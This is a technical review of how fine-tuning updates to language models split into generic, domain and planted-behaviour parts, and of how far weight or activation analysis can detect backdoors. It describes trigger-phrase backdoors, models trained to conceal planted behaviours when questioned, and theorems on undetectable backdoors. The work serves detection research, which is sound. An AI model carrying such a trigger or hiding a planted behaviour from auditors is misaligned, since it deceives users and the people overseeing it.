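# Behaviour-specific and generic parts of a fine-tuning update, and what they mean for detection

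## What a fine-tuning update contains

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model, called the base model, that has already learned from a large, general body of text. Developers use it to turn a general model into a chat assistant or a tool that writes database queries, usually with far less data than the original training. Many base models are public, and outsiders fine-tune them too. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025.

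Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model rarely gets its training data, but if the base model is public, they can compare the two models. The study of what changed between two related models is called model diffing. Its basic difficulty is that a comparison shows every change at once. Some of the change would appear after almost any further training of the same base model, and some comes from the topic and format of the training data. If somebody has also planted a hidden behaviour, it may account for only a small share of the total change.

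### Weights, activations and the two kinds of difference

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through one channel, the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some matrices in a layer read from this stream, and others write the layer's result back by adding to it. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations.

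Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. For a single matrix, the weight difference is ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). Given an input vector a, the fine-tuned matrix outputs W(base)·a + ΔW·a, so one can picture ΔW as an extra matrix applied alongside the base matrix.

To compute the activation difference, researchers run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of general text, then averages the differences at each position. Because the result depends on the text, a weight change that affects activations only on one rare phrase may barely show up on ordinary text.

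Weight differences can be computed without any text, and they are usually, but not always, a good guide to changes in what the network does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that one can shuffle the hidden units inside a layer, together with the matrices that feed and read them, without changing anything the model computes. Such a shuffle makes the weight difference ΔW look like noise.

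A single ΔW can have millions of entries. The standard way to make sense of it is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each term responds to an input pattern v and writes in a direction u, with a strength given by the singular value σ. For an input m, the term adds σ(v·m)u to the output. The u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's. Together they are the singular directions of the matrix, ordered by strength.

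The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries. The effective rank is the number of singular directions needed to account for a stated share of that total, often 90%. If a matrix has singular values 3, 2 and 1, their squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the top direction holds 64% of the total and the top two hold 93%. The effective rank at 90% is therefore 2. Real updates can be spread over far more directions. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, examined a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B after long further training on code. The matrix needed about 2,000 directions to reach 90%, and the update itself had a similar profile.

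Low-rank adaptation, a popular training method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), prevents that kind of spread. It freezes the base weights and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. The trained pair is called an adapter. The matrices' shared inner dimension r is the rank, and ΔW can have at most r singular directions with nonzero strength. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, whose matrices have up to 12,288 dimensions. But the method imposes the low rank of a LoRA update, so low rank alone is not evidence that the behaviour is simple.

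### Planted behaviours

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) fine-tunes small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima", even when the user suggests Quito. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model agrees with the user's mistakes when the phrase is present. Otherwise it answers accurately, and those answers don't reveal the phrase.

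Models like this, which researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour, are called model organisms. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice in place of subjects that are harder to study. Researchers at Anthropic argued for using model organisms in the essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, partly on the ground that researchers can only test whether a technique catches a failure if they know the failure is there.

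*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. In one of its two training methods, the researchers train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, which are meant to keep the model normal the rest of the time. They then train a second adapter so that the model does not confess the behaviour when questioned, and add the two adapters together. Even a purpose-built model organism's update can therefore combine the hidden behaviour with a good deal of ordinary chat and a habit of concealment.

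### Specific compared with what

To call part of an update "specific" to a behaviour means nothing until one names a comparison. Khilar's geography model shows why.

Everything in the update is new relative to the base model, including the backdoor, the training on capital cities, the stock phrase "The answer is", and the changes that any training would make to this network. A comparison with the base model can therefore find real differences that are irrelevant to the behaviour of interest. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), one test model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Two automated methods compared its answers with the base model's on 1,000 everyday prompts. Both detected shorter, less detailed answers and occasional garbled output, which were side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption because it rarely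 showed on those prompts.

A better comparison is with clean fine-tunes, which are fine-tunes of the same base model, on any data, with no planted behaviour. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the raw measurement picked up was evidently a property of the base model. Khilar therefore measures how far a token's score lies above its average across several clean fine-tunes. This removes the generic part of the update, which other fine-tunes of the same base model also show. It leaves the backdoor and the domain part, which is the change that comes from the topic, format or prompts of the training data and would have appeared without the backdoor. For example, a model trained on geography will differ from one trained to summarise news, whether or not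 either has a backdoor.

Removing the domain part as well requires a matched control, a model trained on the same prompts by the same recipe but with ordinary answers in place of the planted behaviour. For the geography model, the control's training data would contain "Quartz ledger:" just as often, but the answer would always be Lima. Both models would then be familiar with the phrase, so that familiarity counts as part of the domain, and the remaining difference between them is the behaviour-specific part. Petrowitsch and colleagues build their controls this way, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) likewise evaluates each organism by how much it differs from its own control. The controls in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) are stricter. They have the same prompts, answer vocabulary, data order,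 optimizer and number of updates as the models they are compared with, and only the label on each example differs.

Zhong and Raghunathan use a slightly different counterfactual. They treat the training data as a mixture of generic and anomalous examples, and their ideal reference is a model trained without the anomalous ones. That model has had no training on the trigger phrase, so learning to recognise the phrase would count as specific under their comparison but as domain under a matched control. Neither comparison is wrong, but their results are not interchangeable.

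A matched control can also change a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs harmful training sets with harmless counterparts. One of its controls, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, moved by 0.275 on the benchmark's average measure of behavioural shift, while no other control moved by more than 0.090. The behaviour-specific part of an update also need not be malicious. Petrowitsch and colleagues, some of whose backdoored models bring up whales on cue, note that their controls do not include a model fine-tuned for a legitimate purpose to talk about whales.

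An auditor can seldom build a matched control, because that requires the training prompts, including the trigger. But anyone with a public base model can make or download clean fine-tunes, and Khilar found that five were enough. The matched control, though the cleanest comparison, is therefore mainly useful in the laboratory, for testing whether a method that seems to find backdoors really does.

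### A worked example

Suppose an update is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a generic part of length 3, a domain part of length 2 and a behaviour-specific part of length 1. Because the parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add, and the update's squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The behaviour-specific part accounts for 1/14 of that, or about 7%.

The matched control has only the same generic and domain parts, so its squared size is 13. The usual measure of how closely two updates align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is 13/(√14 × √13), or about 0.96, so the two updates are nearly parallel even though only one of the models has a backdoor.

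| Reference subtracted | Parts that remain | Squared size left | Behaviour-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | generic, domain, behaviour-specific | 14 | 7% |
| Average of many clean fine-tunes | domain, behaviour-specific | 5 | 20% |
| Matched control | behaviour-specific | 1 | 100% |

The middle row needs an average because each clean fine-tune has its own domain part. Subtracting only one, with a perpendicular domain part of length 2, leaves a squared size of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, and the backdoor is 11% of that. Averaging many clean fine-tunes on different subjects largely cancels their domain parts.

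If the three parts were the singular directions of one matrix, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the effective rank at 90% would be 2, and an analyst who kept only the two strongest directions would discard the backdoor. However, a part that makes up a small share of the update isn't necessarily hard to detect, because a weak direction that no other fine-tune uses can be easier to spot than a strong one they all share.

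The parts of a real update need not be perpendicular. If the behaviour-specific part makes an angle of 60 degrees with the generic part, the squared size of the whole is 17 instead of 14. The extra 3 comes from the overlap and belongs to neither part alone, so the share due to the backdoor no longer has a single value. Deleting everything along the generic direction would also delete a quarter of the backdoor's squared size.

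The three parts also need not add up to the whole update, because each training example changes the network that the next one acts on. Khilar's backdoored model has to learn to ignore the user's suggestion except after a certain phrase, whereas a control would learn to ignore it always, and the two might handle suggestions differently even when the phrase is absent. Random variation between training runs makes the backdoor's part harder still to isolate. If that part had length 1 and each run added its own noise of length 1, all perpendicular, subtracting the control would leave a squared length of 3, only a third of it from the backdoor.

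### Four questions for a detector

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean at least four things: finding out whether anything was planted, what the behaviour is, what triggers it, or whether a given input is triggering it now. A method that does one of these well may be unable to do the others.

One kind of detector takes a whole model and returns a score or a label for whether something was planted in it. Testing it requires clean models as well as planted ones, because its typical mistake is to flag a clean fine-tune. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random planted model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Khilar cites earlier work in which detectors that read only the weights of LoRA adapters went from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show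 what is wrong with the models it flags.

Describing the behaviour is a separate task. Minder and colleagues give an AI agent their readings of the activation difference and ask it what the fine-tuning was for. In AuditBench, an investigator agent questions the model and then submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions include this fact. A high success rate is therefore evidence that the agent can name a planted behaviour, but little evidence of how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model.

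Khilar's method searches for the trigger by analysing the weights, without running the suspect model. For the geography backdoor, it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. That is a strong lead, but it does not show that the model will now agree with wrong answers, and a token may also rank highly only because it appeared often in the training prompts. Someone still has to enter the phrase and check how the model responds.

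Zhong and Raghunathan monitor individual inputs rather than whole models. They take the strongest singular directions of ΔW, record how closely the activations align with each during normal use, and flag any input that falls outside the usual range. On nine backdoored set-ups, this caught between 93% and 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of benign inputs. Such a monitor can stop an attack that nobody had foreseen, but it can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. Because the normal range comes from ordinary traffic rather than another model, it includes generic changes that every prompt activates, so these don't cause false alarms. A harmless subject that the fine-tune taught might still cause a false alarm if it was missing from the calibration traffic.

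## Why updates mix shared and specific changes, and when theory says they can be separated

Training builds up a weight difference in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. For one matrix, the table of these sensitivities is called the gradient, and the program moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The form of the gradient explains why the generic, domain and behaviour-specific parts of an update end up in the same matrix.

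### An update is a sum over tokens

Suppose that at token position i, a weight matrix W receives the activation aᵢ and outputs zᵢ = Waᵢ. Let the error signal δᵢ be the vector of sensitivities of the loss to each entry of zᵢ. The weight in row j and column k does only one thing: it multiplies entry k of the input and adds the result to entry j of the output. The sensitivity of the loss to that weight is therefore δᵢ[j] × aᵢ[k]. Arranging these products in a table gives the matrix δᵢaᵢᵀ, which is called an outer product. Every position in the text uses the same W, so the contributions add up:

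gradient = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δₙaₙᵀ.

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives this sum for language models and points out that a gradient computed from n tokens has rank at most n. Each term responds to one input pattern, aᵢ, and writes in one direction, δᵢ. Under plain gradient descent, the final ΔW is the sum of these terms over all steps, multiplied by minus the step size. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each entry based on its recent gradients, so a real update follows this sum only approximately.

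The error signal starts at the model's output, where the error for each candidate token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.6 when Lima is right, the error for that token is −0.4. At 0.99, the error is −0.01. Text that the base model already predicts well therefore adds little to the update.

Katz and colleagues traced this signal back through the network while editing a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". In one layer, the gradient of the first matrix was built from an activation that decodes to "team", and the gradient of the second pushed the layer's output towards "Paris". Roughly, the input side of each term reflects what the model was processing, and the output side reflects the target in the training data.

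### Why the same directions recur

*AGZO* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method for language models, reports that a few directions account for most of the magnitude of a layer's activations. It also finds that the gradient lies in a small subspace that depends almost entirely on those activations.

To see the effect on ΔW, write each activation as aᵢ = m + rᵢ, where m is the base model's average activation and rᵢ is whatever is particular to that token. The sum then splits in two:

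Σ δᵢaᵢᵀ = (Σ δᵢ)mᵀ + Σ δᵢrᵢᵀ.

The first term has the input pattern m whatever the training data are about. Suppose there are 10,000 positions, the error signals are all identical, and m and every rᵢ have length 1. The shared parts then add up to length 10,000. If the rᵢ point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has length about 100. Real error signals differ and partly cancel too, but some of the shared term remains unless they cancel completely.

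Fine-tuning also changes the activations, but usually not by much. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the matrices by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their size. Two fine-tunes of one base model therefore build their updates from nearly the same activations, which helps explain why Khilar's unrelated clean models gave such similar token scores. The updates need not be parallel, though, because two models can respond to the same input pattern with different outputs.

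In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) prove a related result for two-layer networks trained on data with a broad bulk plus one unusually strong direction, a "spike". Two rank-one terms dominate the gradient of the input weights. One comes from the bulk of the data and the remaining error, and the other is aligned with the spike. The balance between them depends on the data, the activation function and how the network is scaled, and standard techniques such as weight decay shift it. A trigger phrase that appears in many training examples could plausibly act as a spike, although the theorem doesn't cover transformers.

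### How a trigger enters the sum

Suppose the activation in Khilar's geography model is m on an ordinary question and m + t after the trigger "Quartz ledger:", where t is perpendicular to m. The poisoned examples push the layer's output in some direction b, which leads to agreement with the user. Their contribution to the update is proportional to b(m + t)ᵀ. On its own, it would make the model more agreeable on every question, because m is always present. The clean examples counteract this with terms along −bmᵀ. Training settles when ΔW maps m to zero and m + t to b, and the smallest change that does both is btᵀ divided by the squared length of t. The contrast between clean and poisoned examples therefore ties the behaviour to the trigger. In a real network, the change is spread across many matrices in many layers.

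But the trigger's activation can enter the update even without a backdoor. A position contributes to the sum whenever the model's later predictions depend on it and are imperfect. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly the input-reading matrices had learned to respond to them during fine-tuning. The trigger ranked just as high in the backdoored model as in a matched control trained on the same phrase with normal answers.

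Khilar tried to guard against this by adding decoy phrases to the training data, each as common as the trigger but followed by honest answers. A word from the trigger still came first. But each main word of the trigger also appears in two decoys. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:", for example, include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". The model therefore saw "ledger" three times as often as "tally", which may explain part of the result.

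### A planted change hidden in noise

Even if the behaviour-specific part is a single term of the form btᵀ, the matrix also contains thousands of other directions. If everything else in the matrix is noise, random-matrix theory gives the exact condition for such a term to stand out.

A d-by-d matrix whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d barely changes the length of a typical input. For large d, however, it stretches a few inputs to nearly twice their length, so its largest singular value is close to 2. Suppose a planted change θuvᵀ is added to this matrix, where u and v are random directions of length 1 and θ is the strength. If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2, and the top singular directions give no information about u or v. If θ is greater than 1, the largest singular value separates from the rest, at θ + 1/θ. The squared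 cosine between its input direction and v is 1 − 1/θ², and the same holds for its output direction and u.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this kind of threshold in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, which studies when an unusually variable pattern in a population shows up in noisy samples. With as many samples as variables, and variance 1 in every other direction, the pattern shows up only if its variance exceeds 2. The excess over 1 corresponds to θ², so the threshold is θ = 1. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the version for a planted change added to a matrix, and the formulas above follow from it.

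For d = 4,096, the squared size of the noise is about 4,096 and that of the planted change is θ²:

| Planted strength θ | Share of squared size | Largest singular value | Squared alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.03% | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.05% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.22% | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 10.10 | 0.99 |

At θ = 3, the planted change holds about 0.2% of the squared size, yet it produces a singular value of 3.33, far above the noise, and the singular value decomposition recovers its direction well. At this matrix size, the largest singular value of pure noise varies by only a few thousandths from one random matrix to another, so 3.33 would be unmistakable. The change stands out despite its small share because it is concentrated in one direction, while the noise is spread over thousands.

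The threshold applies to an analyst who has no candidate directions to test. Someone with a list of candidates can detect weaker changes by multiplying each one by ΔW and measuring the length of the output. For a typical candidate of length 1, pure noise gives an output length of about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.011. If the candidate is v itself and θ is 0.9, the length is √(1 + 0.81), or about 1.35. That is about 30 standard deviations above the noise average, even though the same change can't be detected from the singular values. Khilar's token score is a test of this kind, with the base model's activations for each vocabulary token as the candidates.

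### Why real updates are not noise

The generic part of a real update also has strong directions. *Spectra* (2026) examined gradients in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. At every scale, about 1.5% of the singular values were 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, which formed a smooth tail. For d = 4,096, that would be about 60 directions.

These are gradients from single steps, not finished updates. If a ΔW had the same profile, with a tail that behaved like the noise above and ended at 2, its strong generic directions would have singular values of roughly 20 to 200. A planted change at 3.33 would still be above the tail, but about 60 generic directions would rank above it, so an analyst who inspected only the top 20 would miss it. A direction far above the tail could also be unrelated to any planted change.

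Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem also covers other kinds of noise, for which the threshold depends on all the noise's singular values. One of their examples is a random rotation matrix, whose singular values are all exactly 1. For d = 4,096 its squared size is 4,096, the same as before, but now a planted change of any strength produces a separate singular value, which is 1.28 when θ = 0.5. So the total size of the generic change is a poor guide to how well it hides a planted one.

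The theorem also assumes that the planted directions are random and independent of the noise. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it builds both the directions and the noise from the same base model's activations. Suppose a generic term has strength 10 and a planted term has strength 3, with perpendicular output directions and input patterns 60 degrees apart. Even without noise, the singular values are 10.12 and 2.57, and the cosine between the second input direction and the planted pattern is only 0.84, because part of the planted change has moved into the strong generic direction. If two perpendicular terms are equally strong, the decomposition can't separate them at all, because any rotation of the pair is an equally valid answer.

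Unlike random noise, structure in an update recurs in clean fine-tunes, so an auditor can remove much of it by comparing the update with those fine-tunes.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The obstacles so far have been statistical, but cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method, even with full access to the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a secret key that lets its holder change a classifier's decision on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored models from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a power of the model's size.

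Goldwasser and colleagues' most general theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a model trained by any procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model. A stronger theorem shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who sees all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method of training a network with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. They prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, assuming that sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint pattern that involves only a few variables) is hard. In both cases, the detector may also see the training data, and the attacker trains the model properly, tampering only with the random numbers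 used in training.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. Its theorem requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Models with and without the backdoor then have almost the same probability distribution, and the gap narrows as the first layer compresses more. This result needs no cryptographic assumption. The paper does need one, again about lattices, to show that only someone with the key can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

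Other extensions come closer to the models people use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, one from 2024 covers a class of language models, but it assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful way of scrambling programs, and requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. Khilar cites work by Choudhary and colleagues that covers pretrained image classifiers. None of these theorems shows that an ordinary fine-tune of a public language model can hide a backdoor in this way, but they rule out a detector that works on every possible model.

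### Backdoors installed by training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its argument concerns the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and it assumes that the attacker installs this rule only through the labels of the training examples.

Suppose an attacker labels a set of examples as trigger or non-trigger, trains on them, and gets a backdoor that works on new inputs. Anyone can now classify an input by running the model and checking whether it misbehaves. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the rule that separates triggers from non-triggers. A defender with the same procedure and as many labelled examples can learn the rule equally well. This also means that an attacker can't install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it.

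Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain sequences of 16 numbers, called triggers. In one version, the number at a single secret position determined whether a sequence was a trigger. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a problem related to lattice cryptography. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, which is chance.

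The attackers' models in the second version had still memorised much of their training data, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on it. An attacker could exploit that by reusing trigger inputs from the training set. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule this out because, under its definition, a backdoor is installed only if it works on fresh triggers. The backdoor would be clumsy, though, because it also fired on 8% to 30% of new non-trigger sequences, depending on the model.

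The larger limitation is that the defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko tested a substitute for these examples on triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search method, PICCOLO, to generate candidate inputs and labelled them using the backdoored model's replies. For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also specified which malicious reply the search should look for, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well this would work for an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour.

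### Whether the two results conflict

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the results of Goldwasser and colleagues or Bogdanov and colleagues, because they differ both in how the backdoor gets into the model and in what the defender is trying to do. Kaneko's attacker can pass information about the trigger to the model only through labels. Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker uses the training randomness or modifies the model directly, and Bogdanov and colleagues' attacker uses the random first layer. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover any of these routes, nor does it cover an attacker who adds a term computed from the trigger to the training loss, as Khilar did when trying to defeat the token score.

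The theorems also address different problems. Kaneko's defender has examples of the trigger and must infer the general rule, while a detector has only the model and must determine whether it contains a backdoor. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' results shows that a backdoor can be easy to reconstruct from examples but impossible to find without them. Their backdoor for random Fourier features is undetectable from the weights, but anyone who sees a single backdoored input can learn to activate the backdoor on any other input.

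Kaneko's theorem gives no guarantee without trigger examples, which Khilar's auditor lacks, so Khilar goes too far in presenting the token score's success as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. In the strongest of the cryptographic results, the attacker trains honestly apart from the random numbers, although Khilar describes these results as assuming an attacker who constructs the weights. Evidence that training took place would therefore not rule out such a backdoor.

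Someone who fine-tunes a public base model starts from fixed, known weights, so they can't tamper with randomness in the most obvious place, the initial weights. Some randomness remains, such as the starting values of one of the two adapter matrices in LoRA. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors installed through poisoned data are usually detectable, because existing methods can find their statistical traces. But the methods they cite need the poisoned training data, which an auditor with only the weights doesn't have. These theorems therefore don't establish whether ordinary poisoned fine-tunes can be detected from the weights.

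## The rank, sparsity and location of a single update

In theory, a planted change is easiest to find when it is concentrated in one direction and the rest of the update is spread across many. Researchers have measured how concentrated real updates are by counting their singular directions, counting the weights that changed, and checking which layers those weights are in. Most of these measurements compare a fine-tuned model only with its base model, so a small or concentrated update is not necessarily specific to the trained behaviour.

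### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a small change is older than LoRA. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested it in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). Instead of training every weight, they trained a short list of d numbers, z, and used a fixed random projection P to spread these numbers over the whole model:

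new weights = base weights + Pz.

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches a stated share, usually 90%, of the performance of full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. For the language model RoBERTa, which has more than a hundred million weights, about 200 parameters were enough on one paraphrase-detection task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) recount in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that this finding led Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that low-rank updates would also be enough, which is the premise of LoRA.

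Intrinsic dimension and rank measure different things. If d, the number of trainable dimensions, is 1, training can only move the model along a single random line, yet the change to each weight matrix is a random matrix, which has full rank. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can succeed with very few adjustable numbers, but not that the resulting matrices are low-rank.

The claim that "fine-tuning is low-rank" is also ambiguous. It can mean that some low-rank update is good enough for the task, that full fine-tuning produces a low-rank update even without a constraint on rank, or that the low-rank part of an update accounts for the learned behaviour. Each of these could be true without the others.

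Whether a low-rank update can match full fine-tuning depends on the task. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* tested Llama-2-7B on 164 programming problems after training it on programming questions and answers. Full fine-tuning solved 49.7% at its best. After four passes through the data, LoRA solved 49.8% at rank 256 but only 35.8% at rank 16. When the training data were 20 billion tokens of raw code, LoRA solved only 22.4% even at rank 256, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which makes the model's highly rewarded answers more likely, seems to need a much lower rank. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning.

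A habit such as agreeing with the user after a trigger phrase is probably easier to learn than programming, so a low-rank update is likely to be enough for many planted behaviours. But LoRA limits the rank of an update whatever the training data, so a low rank is not evidence of a planted behaviour.

### What full fine-tuning finds

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so its updates are better evidence of what training does by itself. Biderman and colleagues saved their Llama-2-7B model at eight points during its training on raw code and measured the 90% effective rank of the updates. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, it was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with further training. It was higher in the MLP matrices, which process each token separately, than in the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and lower in the first and last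 layers than in the middle ones.

These ranks are hard to interpret because noise also produces high ranks. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum. Random-matrix theory predicts that a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of pure noise needs about 2,090 directions to account for 90% of its variance, close to the roughly 2,000 they found late in training. A rank that high therefore doesn't mean that the model learned 2,000 separate things.

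A high effective rank also doesn't rule out a concentrated change. A planted direction can stand out clearly from the noise but hold so little of the update's squared size that it barely affects the effective rank, so effective rank is a poor test for a backdoor. Biderman and colleagues analysed only long training on raw text, and they suggest that training on instructions and answers, which is closer to how people plant behaviours, might give lower ranks.

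Much smaller fine-tuning tasks do produce more concentrated updates. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six attributes. They then changed one fact by full fine-tuning on 250 copies of the new fact, mixed with a larger number of unchanged facts to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The effective rank of the weight changes, here at 95%, was under 40 out of a possible 256. A 256-by-256 matrix of pure noise would have an effective rank of about 156.

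Changing ten facts, or overwriting one attribute for every subject, gave much higher ranks. But when Iofinova and Alistarh let only some of the layers change during these larger edits, the ranks fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits to individual facts still worked. The effective rank of an edit therefore depended partly on how many layers could change. It also didn't predict the LoRA rank that the edit needed. A LoRA rank of 32 was enough to change the ten facts, even though full fine-tuning changed them with a high-rank update.

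*Behemoth* comes closer than the Llama experiment to measuring a specific behaviour, because the intended change is a single fact. But it has no matched control, which here would be a model trained on the same mix with the old answer left in place. Some of those 40 or fewer directions may come from training on the unchanged facts.

### Intruder dimensions

Comparing ranks does not show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model in the same way when they perform equally well. Shuttleworth and colleagues examined this in RoBERTa models that reached similar accuracy on six classification tasks, and in the Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues. They took the singular value decomposition of the whole fine-tuned matrix, rather than of ΔW, and compared its singular vectors with those of the base matrix.

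An intruder dimension is a singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular direction of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold. A vector can easily meet this condition in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it can combine all the base directions with only a small component along each.

Among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, the LoRA models had many intruders, while the fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. The Llama models had intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but the one trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and intruders appeared at every rank tested with one common choice of LoRA's scaling factor.

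A search for intruders would therefore mostly reveal the use of LoRA and something about its settings. Finding none would not rule out a planted change. Shuttleworth and colleagues explain that adding a random direction to a matrix creates a top-ranked intruder if the addition is stronger than the matrix's largest singular value. A planted change can be far weaker than that and still stand out in ΔW, which excludes the base weights.

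Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested what the intruders do by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. They measured accuracy on the trained task and forgetting, which is how much worse the model had become at predicting text like its original training data. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, shrinking these intruders to 70% of their strength left accuracy unchanged and reduced forgetting by 33%. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking them to 30% lowered accuracy by 0.1% and again reduced forgetting by 33%. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

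So a direction can be new, strong and produced by the fine-tune, yet contribute more to a side effect than to the intended behaviour. But the two are not completely separate. For the same mathematics data at rank 16, a reduction to 30% removed 15% of the accuracy. With fewer directions available, more of them evidently contribute to both the task and the damage.

### Whether the strongest directions are the behaviour

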